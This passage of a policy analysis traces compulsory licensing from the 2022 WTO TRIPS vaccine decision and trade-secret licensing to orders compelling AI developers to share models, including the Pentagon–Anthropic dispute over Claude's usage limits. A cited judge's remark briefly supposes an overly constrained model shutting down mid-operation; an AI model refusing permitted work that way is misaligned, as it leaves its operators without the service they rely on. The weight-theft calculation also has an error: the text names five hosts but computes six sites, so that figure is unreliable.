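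The United States, the EU, India and South Africa then negotiated a compromise. A draft that followed the European approach leaked in March 2022, and Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, the WTO's Director-General, circulated it to all members on 3 May. One passage, which the four had not settled, would have excluded any developing country that had exported more than 10 per cent of the world's vaccine doses in 2021, which meant only China. China objected to a formal exclusion but said on 10 May that it would not use the decision anyway. WTO members adopted the final text on 17 June 2022.

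### A waiver becomes an export rule

The table sets the original proposal beside the WTO's *Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022).

| | Proposal by India and South Africa | Decision of 17 June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Anything needed to prevent, contain or treat COVID-19 | COVID-19 vaccines, including their ingredients and manufacturing processes |
| Intellectual property | Patents, copyright, industrial designs and trade secrets | Patents |
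| Countries | All WTO members | Developing countries, though the text encourages those that already make COVID-19 vaccines to stay out |
| Duration | Until vaccination was widespread and most people in the world were immune; after a revision in May 2021, at least three years | Five years, which members may extend |
| Exports | No limit | Any share of production, but only to other eligible countries |
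| Payment to the patent owner | None required | Adequate remuneration, which may take humanitarian aims into account |

In *The June 17, 2022 WTO Ministerial Decision on the TRIPS Agreement* (2022), James Love of Knowledge Ecology International, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, called the decision "a narrow and temporary exception to an export restriction, not a waiver". He wrote that the proposed waiver would have suspended 40 of the 73 articles in TRIPS for COVID-19 products, while the decision changed the effect of one 20-word paragraph, which requires a compulsory licensee to produce mainly for its own country.

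The export rule matters most to small countries. Suppose a country needs 20 million doses, and "mainly" means more than half. A factory there could export just under 20 million doses, so it could make at most about 40 million, which may be too few to pay for the plant. A factory in India could sell hundreds of millions of doses at home and export nearly as many. Under the 2022 decision, the factory in the small country could export everything it made.

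Much of the rest restated powers that governments already had. For example, the decision excused a manufacturer from first asking the patent owner for a licence, which TRIPS already allowed in an emergency. But Love saw some practical gains. A country could notify the WTO after it granted a licence instead of before the vaccines shipped. The decision also cited World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines on remuneration, which Love had written, and he expected the citation to help officials set royalties.

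But the decision left out most of the companies that knew how to make vaccines. Rich countries could not export under it, and it encouraged developing countries with vaccine factories not to use it. According to KEI, Okonjo-Iweala seemed to defend this as a way to protect new manufacturers in Africa from competition. That may be sensible industrial policy, but it is a slow way to supply vaccines in an emergency, because many of the new manufacturers would first have had to build a factory.

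### Unequal supply and public money

Supporters of the waiver pointed first to the unequal distribution of vaccines. By the autumn of 2020, rich countries with 13 per cent of the world's people had reserved 51 per cent of the doses that companies had promised to sell. According to 2022 WHO figures cited in Bio.News' *WTO Ministerial ends, no expansion of COVID IP waiver*, the WHO's African region had received 56 doses per 100 people, 40 per cent of what it needed to fully vaccinate 70 per cent of its population. Strzyżyńska's Guardian article *WTO fails to reach agreement on providing global access to Covid treatments* cites research finding that more than half of COVID-19 deaths in low- and middle-income countries could have been avoided with the same access to vaccines as in rich countries.

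These figures measure the harm done by unequal access, and patents were only one possible cause of that inequality. Rich countries had bought the first doses in advance, and governments also held back doses made on their territory. India restricted exports in the spring of 2021, when infections there rose sharply, although its largest producer had AstraZeneca's permission to make the company's vaccine. A waiver could have helped the countries still waiting for doses only if it had led to more production.

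Supporters also argued that taxpayers had already paid for much of the research. Moderna developed its vaccine with scientists at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), and the government paid for much of the testing. *On Compulsory Licensing of Trade Secrets to Safeguard Public Health* (Gurgula and McDonagh, 2025) adds that the US government issued 59 authorisations that let private companies, including Moderna, use patents without the owners' consent. Moderna therefore benefited from the kind of patent override that poorer countries wanted.

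The US government could have required Moderna to teach foreign manufacturers to make its vaccine as a condition of its funding, but it did not. Public funding also gives a weaker reason to waive Pfizer's patents than Moderna's. Pfizer took no American money to develop its vaccine, although its partner BioNTech had a German grant. A waiver would have treated Pfizer and Moderna alike. India and South Africa had not paid for the research, so their claim rested more on need than on a funder's rights.

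### Production capacity and incentives

Opponents replied that vaccine makers lacked materials and trained staff, and that permission to use a patent would supply neither. Moderna's and Pfizer's vaccines need special fats to carry messenger RNA (mRNA) into the body's cells, which use it to make a harmless piece of the virus. Few companies made these fats in 2020, so a new manufacturer would have competed with existing ones for the same supplies. BIO, the American biotechnology industry's lobby group, says that companies produced more than 11 billion doses in 2021 without a waiver, enough to give every adult in the world two shots.

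That total gives little indication of when poorer countries got their share. Some manufacturers in those countries also had spare capacity. Gurgula and McDonagh report that vaccine companies refused licences to several of them and rejected requests to share technology through a pool set up by the WHO. Such a manufacturer could work quickly when the vaccine's owner helped. AstraZeneca licensed the Serum Institute of India in June 2020, and the institute had tens of millions of doses ready when India approved the vaccine the following January. Opponents of the waiver can cite this as a success for voluntary licensing, but it also shows that a factory in a developing country could find the materials and staff.

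The industry's other main objection was that companies, which had produced several effective vaccines within about a year, might not try as hard in the next pandemic if they expected to lose their rights. Thomas Cueni, the head of the international drug industry federation, called even the limited 2022 decision "a disservice to the scientists that left no stone unturned", European Pharmaceutical Review reported.

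German chemical firms kept inventing after 1918, but that is only partly reassuring about a vaccine waiver, because a pandemic vaccine earns most of its money during the pandemic, when the waiver would apply. If governments waived patents in every pandemic, a company that relied on sales at patent-protected prices would have little reason to prepare for one.

In 2020, governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and some paid for trials and factories. Vaccine makers would have kept these payments even if other countries had later copied their vaccines. Pfizer's vaccine brought in about $37 billion in 2021, mostly from countries that were unlikely to use a waiver. The objection that a waiver weakens incentives is therefore strongest if governments do not intend to pay in advance next time.

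### Licences one at a time

Opponents also said that countries did not need a waiver because they could already grant compulsory licences. One study counted 176 uses of compulsory licensing and similar exceptions in TRIPS by 89 countries between 2001 and 2016, about 60 per cent of them compulsory licences or government use. Canada, Germany, Israel, Chile and others made compulsory licences easier to grant soon after the pandemic began.

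Most earlier licences covered drugs for HIV, hepatitis C and similar diseases. A few patents may protect such a drug, but dozens may protect a vaccine, with different owners in different countries. A manufacturer that wanted to sell the vaccine across a continent would need a separate licence in every country where a relevant patent was in force.

Exporting under a compulsory licence was harder still. By June 2022, 19 years after the procedure was created, only Rwanda and Bolivia had notified the WTO that they wanted to import medicine this way. KEI says that in several cases it worked on, the importing country would not notify the WTO until it had a supplier, and the supplier's government would not act until the importing country had notified. Notifications also involve trade and foreign ministers, who are more exposed than health officials to pressure from the US or the EU.

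Love supported the waiver but thought that governments had overlooked better tools in the existing treaty. When a company has broken competition law, for example by charging excessive prices, TRIPS lifts the limit on exports. It also lets a government or court restrict a patent owner's remedy to royalties, so that the manufacturer can continue production and may export its whole output. Love says countries have used both routes far more than the special export procedure. This weakens the claim that TRIPS left governments without options, though a manufacturer that starts without a licence and hopes for a lenient court takes a large risk.

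### Moderna's pledge and the South African hub

On 8 October 2020, six days after India and South Africa made their proposal, Moderna promised not to enforce its COVID-19 patents against other vaccine makers while the pandemic lasted. If patents had been the main obstacle, other companies should have been able to copy its vaccine after that.

In 2021 the WHO set up a hub at Afrigen, a company in Cape Town, to develop an mRNA vaccine and teach manufacturers in other countries to make it. Afrigen decided to reproduce Moderna's vaccine, but Moderna refused to license its trade secrets. By early 2022 Afrigen had made a small laboratory batch without them, using the vaccine's published genetic sequence and help from South African university scientists. A factory has to make the same vaccine every time, in far larger quantities, and give regulators evidence that it does. Gurgula and McDonagh conclude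 that Moderna's refusal delayed the hub. The NIH eventually shared its own know-how.

They explain why a vaccine is harder to copy than an ordinary pill. A pill usually contains a small, stable molecule, and a chemist who knows its structure can often work out a new way to make it, even if the original manufacturer keeps its method secret. Vaccines and many other new medicines contain large, fragile molecules, and changing how they are made can change the product. Each patent may describe its own invention well enough, but the patents together may not explain how to combine dozens of inventions into a finished vaccine. The company can keep the rest secret, including its process settings and the biological samples it starts from.

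Patents may still have held back other manufacturers, because Moderna's pledge gave them only limited protection from lawsuits. It covered only the pandemic, so a company deciding whether to build a factory had to consider that Moderna might sue it afterwards. Other companies also held patents on parts of the technology, such as the fat particles, and had made no such pledge. In March 2022 Moderna made its pledge permanent for 92 poorer countries, but South Africa was not one of them. The hub's experience is therefore good evidence that secrecy delayed production, but weaker evidence that patents did not matter.

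The original proposal included trade secrets, and its supporters criticised the 2022 decision for dropping them. But waiving the treaty's rules on trade secrets would not have made Moderna hand over its process. It would only have allowed a country to stop protecting trade secrets under its own law. That would have helped a rival manufacturer there only if the country's regulator had the manufacturing file or an engineer working there knew the process.

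### Bolivia's order

Bolivia tried to import a vaccine under the procedure Rwanda had used for HIV drugs. Biolyse, a small Canadian company, wanted to make a version of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, but Johnson & Johnson refused it a licence. In May 2021 Bolivia agreed to buy 15 million doses from Biolyse if the company could get a compulsory licence, and notified the WTO.

Canadian law allows export licences only for medicines on an official list, and no COVID-19 vaccine was on it. Biolyse asked the government to add one, but the government did not, so Biolyse never got its licence and Bolivia got no vaccine from the company.

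National law caused much of the trouble here, as it had when Apotex supplied Rwanda. Love points out that India and China have simpler procedures. India's patent office must grant an export licence once the importing country has granted its own licence or otherwise allowed the import. Nobody had tested the Indian law by June 2022.

Even with a Canadian licence, Biolyse might not have been able to make the vaccine. Johnson & Johnson grew it in a special line of human cells, and Biolyse had never produced vaccines commercially. Biolyse said it could make the vaccine, but without Johnson & Johnson's help it would have had to develop its own process and prove to regulators that its vaccine was safe and effective. Bolivia's case shows that the licensing procedure could stop a supplier before anyone found out whether a lack of know-how would also have stopped it.

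### Compulsory licences for trade secrets

Britain can already grant a compulsory licence on a patent or authorise its use for government purposes, but it has no comparable power over trade secrets. If the government licensed a vaccine patent and the owner refused to explain how to make the vaccine, the licence might be useless. Gurgula and McDonagh propose to close this gap in British law.

The obvious substitute is the file that a company gives the medicines regulator, since it describes how the company makes the product. A rival could ask for the file under Britain's freedom of information law, but the regulator usually blacks out whatever the company has marked as confidential. The law exempts information that a company gave in confidence, even if disclosure would serve the public interest. For other trade secrets, the regulator must weigh secrecy against the public interest in disclosure.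 Nobody has yet obtained a manufacturing process this way, and Gurgula and McDonagh doubt that it would work.

They would let the state license the secret directly. The order could accompany a compulsory patent licence, or stand alone if the patents had expired but the process was still secret. It would cover the manufacturing information and a sample of the product, so the new manufacturer could compare its version with the original. The state could grant the order in an emergency or for other reasons.

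The terms would follow the agreements that companies already sign when one teaches another to make its product. The order would define what the owner must transfer, require the recipient to keep it confidential, restrict its later use and set fair compensation. It would also need some means of enforcement. Gurgula and McDonagh argue that, with such safeguards, the scheme would be compatible with TRIPS and with the right to property in the European Convention on Human Rights.

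A confidential licence takes less from the owner than publication does, but the licensee is likely to be a competitor. A patent licence can end when a crisis does, and the owner can then sue a licensee who continues to use the patent. But engineers cannot forget a process they have learned, and it may be hard to prove that they later used it for a different product. Gurgula and McDonagh recognise that limits on trade secrets would have to work differently from limits on patents, so their scheme restricts what the licensee may do afterwards.

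Enforcement is harder than the legal design suggests. A court can order a company to hand over documents and samples, but much of the know-how is in its employees' heads. AstraZeneca wanted the Serum Institute to succeed, whereas an unwilling owner could answer only the exact questions it was asked. Fines might help if the order named specific tasks, such as training a set number of people or getting a first batch to pass agreed tests. Even then, the owner could blame a failure on the new factory.

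There are a few partial precedents for forcing a company to share its know-how. The EU's Data Act, which gives users of connected products access to the data they generate, can require a company to pass on data containing trade secrets if the recipient can keep them confidential. The legal scholars David Levine and Joshua Sarnoff find that the US government can make companies share secrets in several ways, including through the Defense Production Act, and they want Congress to add a clear power to do so in emergencies. None of these has yet forced a vaccine maker to teach a rival its process. The proposal for medicines is the closest model for ordering an AI developer to share its know-how.

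### The decision since 2022

The WTO decision seems to have had no effect on vaccine production. Bio.News, which belongs to BIO, claimed in early 2024 that nobody had used or needed it. BIO had opposed the waiver and has an interest in saying so, but a country that used the decision would have had to notify the WTO, so a false claim about its use would be easy to expose. The waiver's supporters had also predicted that the decision would have no effect. India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, said in June 2022 that it would take two and a half to three years to raise money and build a plant. The plant would then have about two years before the export limit returned and left much of its capacity idle.

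Goyal's estimate also counts against the original proposal. If members had agreed to the waiver in October 2020, a company that built a new plant would have produced its first doses in 2023, when the world had more vaccine than it could use. Only manufacturers that could adapt an existing plant might have helped earlier, and to make mRNA vaccines they would also have needed know-how.

The WTO decision ends on 17 June 2027 unless members extend it. It also gave members six months to decide whether to cover tests and treatments. Medicines Law & Policy's *WTO Covid-19 TRIPS Decision* argued that it would have been most useful for treatments. COVID-19 pills such as Pfizer's Paxlovid contain small molecules, which generic companies can make without the patent owner's help. But Pfizer had already agreed in November 2021 to let generic companies supply 95 countries, so covering treatments would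 have been most valuable to the middle-income countries excluded from that agreement.

Members missed the deadline in December 2022 and gave themselves more time. The United States asked its International Trade Commission to study the question, but the commission's report avoided specific conclusions, according to Geneva Health Files' *A Wait In Vain?*. In December 2023 the 65 co-sponsors tried again and failed. Third World Network, a campaign group, names the United States, the EU, Switzerland and Britain among the opponents of the extension, though Bio.News writes that the United States never took a formal position before the WTO's conference in February 2024. That month the WTO (2024) reported that members could not reach consensus, which ended the attempt.

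WTO members have made no progress in the wider debate since then. South Centre's *Analysis of Intellectual Property Issues Ahead of the WTO 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) reports that they met in December 2025 and could not agree to submit any TRIPS question for decision at their conference in Cameroon the following March.

### Europe's crisis licences

The EU, which had resisted the waiver, has since given itself a stronger power to license patents. Its *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645* (2025) lets the European Commission grant one licence that is valid throughout the EU. Previously, each member state could grant a licence only for its own territory, which was of little use for a vaccine with ingredients from one country and a bottling plant in another. The regulation entered into force on 19 January 2026, according to *Access to inventions in EU emergencies* (2026), a summary by the law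 firm Cuatrecasas.

The Commission can use the power only after the EU has declared a crisis under one of several listed laws. It publishes a notice, takes advice from a body of national experts, and hears from the patent owner and possible licensees. It may grant the licence only if it finds that the EU needs the invention to supply an indispensable product and that voluntary agreements or other measures could not provide access in a reasonable time. The licence ends automatically with the crisis, and the licensee may not export what it makes.

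The Commission also sets the owner's payment. It considers the licensee's expected revenue, what the two sides would have agreed to in a voluntary deal, any public money the owner received for the invention, and how much of the research cost the owner has already recovered. Supporters of the WTO waiver had argued that public funding should count against patent owners, and under this rule it can lower their payment.

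The regulation covers published patent applications as well as patents, because a crisis may require new technology and a patent office can take years to grant a patent. If the office later rejects the application, the applicant must repay the money it received for the licence.

But the regulation states that it "does not impose any obligation to disclose trade secrets". In its first proposal, the Commission had tried to help licensees get the information they needed. Negotiators then strengthened the protection of secrets. *Trade secret guardrails toughened in EU's agreement on crisis licensing bill* (Preiss, 2025) calls this a win for companies like Pfizer and Moderna. The Commission may bring the owner and the licensee together and expects them not to obstruct the licence, but it cannot order the owner to explain its process. A European company that wanted to copy an mRNA vaccine could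 therefore face the same problem as Afrigen, even with a licence for every patent.

### The Pandemic Agreement

In May 2025, WHO members adopted the Pandemic Agreement, a treaty on preparing for and responding to pandemics, but left its most disputed part, an annex, for later. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and in return get a share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Unlike a patent waiver, this could provide finished doses to a country with no vaccine factory.

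Countries disagree about how to make companies keep their side of the exchange. According to Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*, rich countries wanted to let researchers use the genetic sequences anonymously. Developing countries feared that nobody could then tell which company owed them vaccines, and wanted users to sign enforceable contracts with the WHO.

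WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) announced on 13 November 2026, after a ninth round of talks, that members still aimed to finish the agreement's annex for the World Health Assembly in May 2027. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that they have planned three more rounds between January and March. The agreement does not yet bind anyone because, as Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) explains, countries cannot sign and ratify it until the annex is ready.

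Gurgula and McDonagh had proposed an article for the agreement that would have let states compel companies to transfer technology in a pandemic. The text members adopted has no mechanism for licensing trade secrets without the owner's consent.

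## Compelling a developer to give access to an AI model

AI developers control their models mostly through secrecy, so a compulsory licence alone would not give anyone access to a model. The state would also have to order the developer to act, for example by serving certain customers from its own computers, giving copies of the weights to other organisations, or teaching others how it trained the model.

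### Service through the developer's own interface

Under a service order, the developer keeps the weights and answers requests through its API on terms the state sets. A hospital or small laboratory could use the model with an ordinary computer and an internet connection. If the developer doesn't have enough spare chips for the extra requests, other customers have to wait, so the order must specify whose requests come first.

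Nobody outside the developer receives the weights, so the security risk comes mainly from the new customers, who might misuse the model or distil it. The developer can limit both risks if the order lets it monitor accounts and close those that break its rules. An unwilling developer might supply poor service, so the state could require it to give the new customers the same version and speed that other customers get, and check by sending its own requests.

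Developers publish prices for API access, so an official can order service at the list price, which is much easier than valuing a new drug. But there is no list price for a model that a developer uses only internally, or for service on terms the developer doesn't offer to anyone.

### Copies of the weights for approved hosts

A state could instead make the developer copy its weights to a few approved hosts, such as cloud companies or national laboratories, which would run the model for other users. The state might prefer this if the developer could not serve everyone, or if officials did not want to depend on a company that could switch the service off. The hosts would need suitable chips and the software to run the model. A machine with eight such chips can run a model the size of Grok 2.5, but serving thousands of users at once would take many machines.

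Each host also gives thieves another target. Suppose that every site holding the weights has a 2 per cent chance of losing them in a year, independently of the others. A developer with one site faces a 2 per cent risk. If it has to supply five hosts, the risk rises to:

1 − 0.98⁶ = 11.4%

In the earlier example, a model whose profits fell quickly was worth about $95 million to its developer. If a theft would destroy that value, the extra risk of theft would cost the developer up to $9 million. A fair payment would cover that cost and any sales lost to the hosts. It would not cover the harm to other people if the thieves removed the model's safeguards.

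The order could limit the hosts to a stated purpose and period, as TRIPS requires of a patent licence. But a time limit would be less effective for model weights than for a patent, because the state can tell a host to delete its files but can hardly prove that no copy remains.

### Training know-how

Few organisations could use a developer's know-how, which includes its training code, its methods for selecting data and what its engineers have learned from failed attempts. To train a model, a recipient would need its own engineers, a very large number of chips and months of time. Other AI developers would therefore benefit most.

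Know-how also applies to later models, so a leak could help rivals or foreign governments for years. This makes it the hardest of the three to price. The closest market comparisons are deals in which a large company licenses a smaller one's technology and hires its staff, as Google did with the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024. Those employees had agreed to move, whereas an order to share know-how would depend on people who might not want to help. Gurgula and McDonagh's proposed terms for vaccine secrets, with defined tasks and limits on later use, could also apply to AI know-how, but they would be similarly hard to enforce.

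### A vaccine model in a pandemic

Suppose a new virus is spreading and one developer's model is far better than any other at designing vaccines. It can suggest which of the virus's proteins a vaccine should copy and how to alter that protein so that it keeps its shape. A health ministry wants 50 laboratories to use the model for six months.

With a service order, the laboratories could start within days. If each spent $1,000 a day at the list price, the total would be about $9 million. The model's safeguards might hinder their research, because developers commonly train models to refuse some questions about dangerous viruses, and vaccine researchers may need the answers. A developer that runs the model itself can relax the refusals for 50 approved accounts and keep them for everyone else. If hosts had the weights, the ministry would have to trust each of them to do the same.

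Weights would be more useful than the service to laboratories in a country that feared being cut off. The June 2026 export controls that led Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days, according to MeriTalk's *CRS Report Outlines Congressional Options in Anthropic Dispute* (2026). A foreign laboratory using either model would have had to stop work.

A government could do little to compel access to a model held on servers abroad. Brazil could license Merck's efavirenz patent because Brazil had granted that patent, but it has no comparable power over weights on a server in the United States. It could threaten to exclude the developer from its market, but that might work only if the company had many Brazilian customers.

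An order to share know-how would probably come too late, since another developer would need months to train its own model. A smaller transfer might still help. For example, if the developer had adapted a general model to biology, it could show another company how to do the same with a general model that was already running.

Even immediate access might not save much time. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the COVID-19 virus on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the NIH finalised their vaccine's design two days later. American regulators authorised the vaccine on 18 December. Trials and production took up most of that time, and a better design tool would have done little to shorten them. But researchers had studied related viruses for years, and a model might save far more time with an unfamiliar virus. A ministry should also check whether it needs the closed model, because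 some specialised tools, such as the University of Washington's RFdiffusion, have public weights.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

In the United States, the Defense Production Act of 1950 could support a service order. It lets the president direct private companies to meet national defence needs, including domestic emergencies. The Associated Press reports that presidents have used it to obtain medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic and baby formula during a shortage in 2022. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic.

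Anthropic had sold its model Claude to the Pentagon under a contract that prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that within 180 days all Pentagon AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept this term. Officials warned that if he refused, they might cancel the contract, label the company a supply chain risk, or invoke the Act.

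Alan Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* that whether the Act would have let Hegseth do this depends on what he demanded. A priority order would have required Anthropic to answer the Pentagon's requests before those of other customers, but with the same product. The government regularly places such orders, including for software, and nobody disputed its power to do so.

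The Act also lets the president make a company accept a contract. He can allocate materials, services and facilities too, "upon such conditions" as he thinks necessary. During the Korean War, the government used allocation to divide aluminium and copper between military and civilian production. It has rarely used the allocation power since, apart from redirecting medical supplies during the pandemic, so courts have had little occasion to interpret it.

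Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted Claude without the limits in the contract. The government could argue that this was the product Anthropic already sold, with the same weights and abilities, on different terms. Anthropic could answer that the limits were part of its service and that it didn't offer unrestricted Claude to anyone. This matters because federal rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply.

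James Baker, a former chief judge of the US military's highest court, found that some agencies believe they can require a company to supply products it does not ordinarily make. He argues that Congress would have needed to grant that power clearly. The Supreme Court has also become sceptical of agencies that claim vast powers under vague statutes. Even so, Rozenshtein thinks the Act's broad language on conditions arguably favours the government here.

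Hegseth could also have demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the safeguards it had learned. A retrained model looks much more like a new product, although the government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of services includes developing critical technology. Rozenshtein compares this demand to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A judge in New York refused one of those requests. The government would have had a stronger case against Anthropic, because the Act expressly allows compulsion, whereas the FBI had relied on a general law about court orders.

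Forced retraining would also raise a free speech question. Courts have not settled whether decisions about how a model responds are editorial choices. If they are, the government would be making Anthropic express values it rejects.

If the Pentagon had demanded Claude's weights and removed the safeguards itself, it might not have had to force Anthropic to retrain the model. But Anthropic does not offer its weights to customers, so the argument about new products would still have applied.

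### What the government did instead

On 26 February the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, threatened to end Anthropic's contract and label the company a supply chain risk, but he no longer mentioned the Defense Production Act. Anthropic refused to drop its limits. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out, according to Republic World's *Why Trump-Anthropic Row Puts US' Defense Production Act In Spotlight?* (2026). The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

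The government therefore stopped buying Claude instead of compelling Anthropic to supply it. Rival developers gave the Pentagon an alternative to Anthropic, just as generic manufacturers gave the government an alternative to Bayer in the Cipro dispute. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon, and xAI had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for classified work. A government that can buy a comparable model elsewhere has less reason to force anyone to sell. Rozenshtein also noticed a contradiction in the threats, which treated Anthropic's technology as both a risk to the military and so essential that the company must provide it.

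Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had designated it under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The courts have reached opposite results.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington, DC |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| First ruling | On 26 March a judge suspended the designation | In April the appeals court refused to suspend it |
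| Main ruling | On 27 August the judge set the designation aside | On 25 September the court upheld it by two votes to one |

Judge Rita Lin noted that the government had banned defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the record offered to justify these measures "slim". On 3 September, the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that the Pentagon insisted Anthropic was still a designated risk after the ruling. A designation under another law was still in force.

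The appeals court in Washington held that the Pentagon had acted reasonably and rejected Anthropic's claim that the designation was retaliation for its views on AI safety. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail. Anthropic said it might ask the full court to review the decision, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

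Both cases concern the government's power to exclude a supplier, so neither decides whether it could have forced Anthropic to supply Claude. The April order suggests one reason a developer might struggle to persuade a court to suspend an order to supply its model. MeriTalk reported that the judges weighed what they called "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court interference with military purchasing during a conflict, and sided with the government. A developer forced to provide a service it considered dangerous could argue that its harm was not only financial.

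Congress moved the Act's expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). ASA's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11* (2026) lists the extension among the provisions of the temporary funding bill that the House passed. Trump signed the bill on 2 September. In October his administration said it would use the Act to increase petrol and diesel production. If Congress does not renew the Act again, the powers that Hegseth threatened to use will lapse.

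### How the demand differs from a drug licence

Natco's compulsory licence for Nexavar covered only kidney and liver cancer, and a generic drug still needs a regulator's approval. The state overrides the patent owner's refusal to let others make the drug, but it keeps the safety checks and limits what the licensee may do. The Pentagon, by contrast, wanted Claude's developer to remove its own limits and allow every lawful use. The Pentagon could have tested Claude itself, but it would then have been judging the safety of a change it wanted.

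Bayer did not object to cancer patients taking sorafenib, so its dispute with Natco was about money and control of its invention. A royalty could address at least part of that complaint. Anthropic, however, objected to what the Pentagon might do with Claude, and a higher price would not have resolved that objection.

Some drug companies have also objected to particular uses of their products. In 2016 Pfizer restricted the sale of several drugs to stop American prisons from using them in executions. If a state licensed another manufacturer to supply the prisons, Pfizer would receive a royalty. The royalty would not address its objection, but Pfizer would not have to make the drugs for the prisons itself. By contrast, a service order would require Anthropic to run Claude for the Pentagon every day, and a retraining order would require its engineers to build the version it objected to.

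Anthropic objected partly on practical grounds, arguing that the technology was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Independent tests could help settle that question. A government could let an outside body decide whether a model was reliable enough for a particular use, much as a medicines regulator does with drugs, and compel access only if the model passed. But tests would not resolve the objection that mass surveillance is wrong even when it works perfectly.

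### Who decides on military use

The government replied that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use their tools. Trump wrote that the decision "belongs to your Commander-in-Chief". Parnell said the Pentagon would not let any company dictate how it made operational decisions. Voters can remove a president but have no say over who runs Anthropic. A company that answers to nobody on military questions could impose limits for bad reasons as easily as for good ones.

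A military user also has to know that a system will work when needed. An AI developer that runs its own model can refuse a request, whereas someone who sells a truck cannot stop it once it is in use. In Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, argues that the California court gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Even so, the institute accepts that a company may decline the government's business, an option that an order under the Defense Production Act would take away.

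Rozenshtein wants Congress, rather than Anthropic or the Pentagon, to set the rules for military AI. If a developer agrees to allow every lawful use, the agreement limits the military only as far as the law does, and Congress has passed no substantive rules on military AI. MeriTalk describes several bills that would set some. Senator Elissa Slotkin's bill would prohibit the use of AI for mass surveillance and require explicit human authorisation for lethal drone strikes.

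Pentagon officials said they had no interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, a law against both would barely restrict the military's plans and would address much of Anthropic's objection. The government could then argue more convincingly that a developer had to accept the decision of elected officials, because Congress would have decided the matter.

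### Data sharing in the case against Google

Competition law offers another way to compel access. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally monopolised online search, partly by paying Apple and other phone makers to make it their default search engine. Sumit Sharma (2026) explains in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work* that Google must now share with "qualified competitors" its index of the web and data on how people use its search engine. It must also let them show its search results and text advertisements under licence.

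Letting rivals show Google's results resembles a service order, since Google does the work on its own computers. Rivals may use these results for no more than 40 per cent of their queries in the first year, and a smaller share later, which pushes them to build their own search engines. Sharing the index and user data resembles a transfer of weights, because rivals can keep what they receive. Sharma thinks the remedy will work only if prices are close to Google's costs and the data is recent. He also criticises the judgment for letting Google continue to pay for default placement, which could leave rivals unable to reach customers, as happened to the telephone makers who could use Bell's patents.

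Google asked Mehta to suspend the sharing of search data while it appealed, arguing that it could never recover trade secrets once rivals had seen them (Storyboard18, *Google seeks delay on sharing search data as it appeals antitrust ruling*, 2026). A developer ordered to hand over weights would make the same argument. Mehta refused because any sharing was still months away. The plaintiffs must give 45 days' notice before the sharing starts, and Google can then ask again for a suspension (Business Standard, *Judge denies Google bid to pause search data-sharing order in monopoly case*).

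The remedies took effect on 3 February 2026, but by late May Google had not had to share anything. The committee overseeing the process had not yet set the licence terms, the privacy safeguards or the criteria for a qualified competitor. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine* (2026) reports that Google wants the appeals court at least to exclude AI companies such as OpenAI, which it says are succeeding without its help. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reports that the Justice Department and Google asked the court to hear the case as early as 9 December.

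A web index stays useful for years if its owner keeps updating it, so rivals may still benefit if court-ordered access takes more than two years to arrive. An AI model would be obsolete by then, so the court would have to order access to each new model too. Before ordering any access, the court would have to find that the developer had broken competition law, which is difficult to prove when the leading developer changes so often.

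### Public shares instead of access

Senator Sanders's proposal would give the public half of the large AI companies, but not access to their models. His bill, published in June 2026, would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to pay a one-time tax of 50 per cent of their stock. Companies with other businesses would have to separate their AI business so that the tax applied only to it. The shares would go into a public fund run by seven people whom the president would nominate and the Senate confirm. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

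Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth about $7 trillion and could pay out 5 per cent of its value each year. That is $350 billion, or roughly $1,000 for each American. The fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, and Sanders concedes that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

This bill would give a hospital or rival developer no right to use a model. Unlike a compulsory licence, it would provide no payment to the existing owners and would let the public keep its shares indefinitely.

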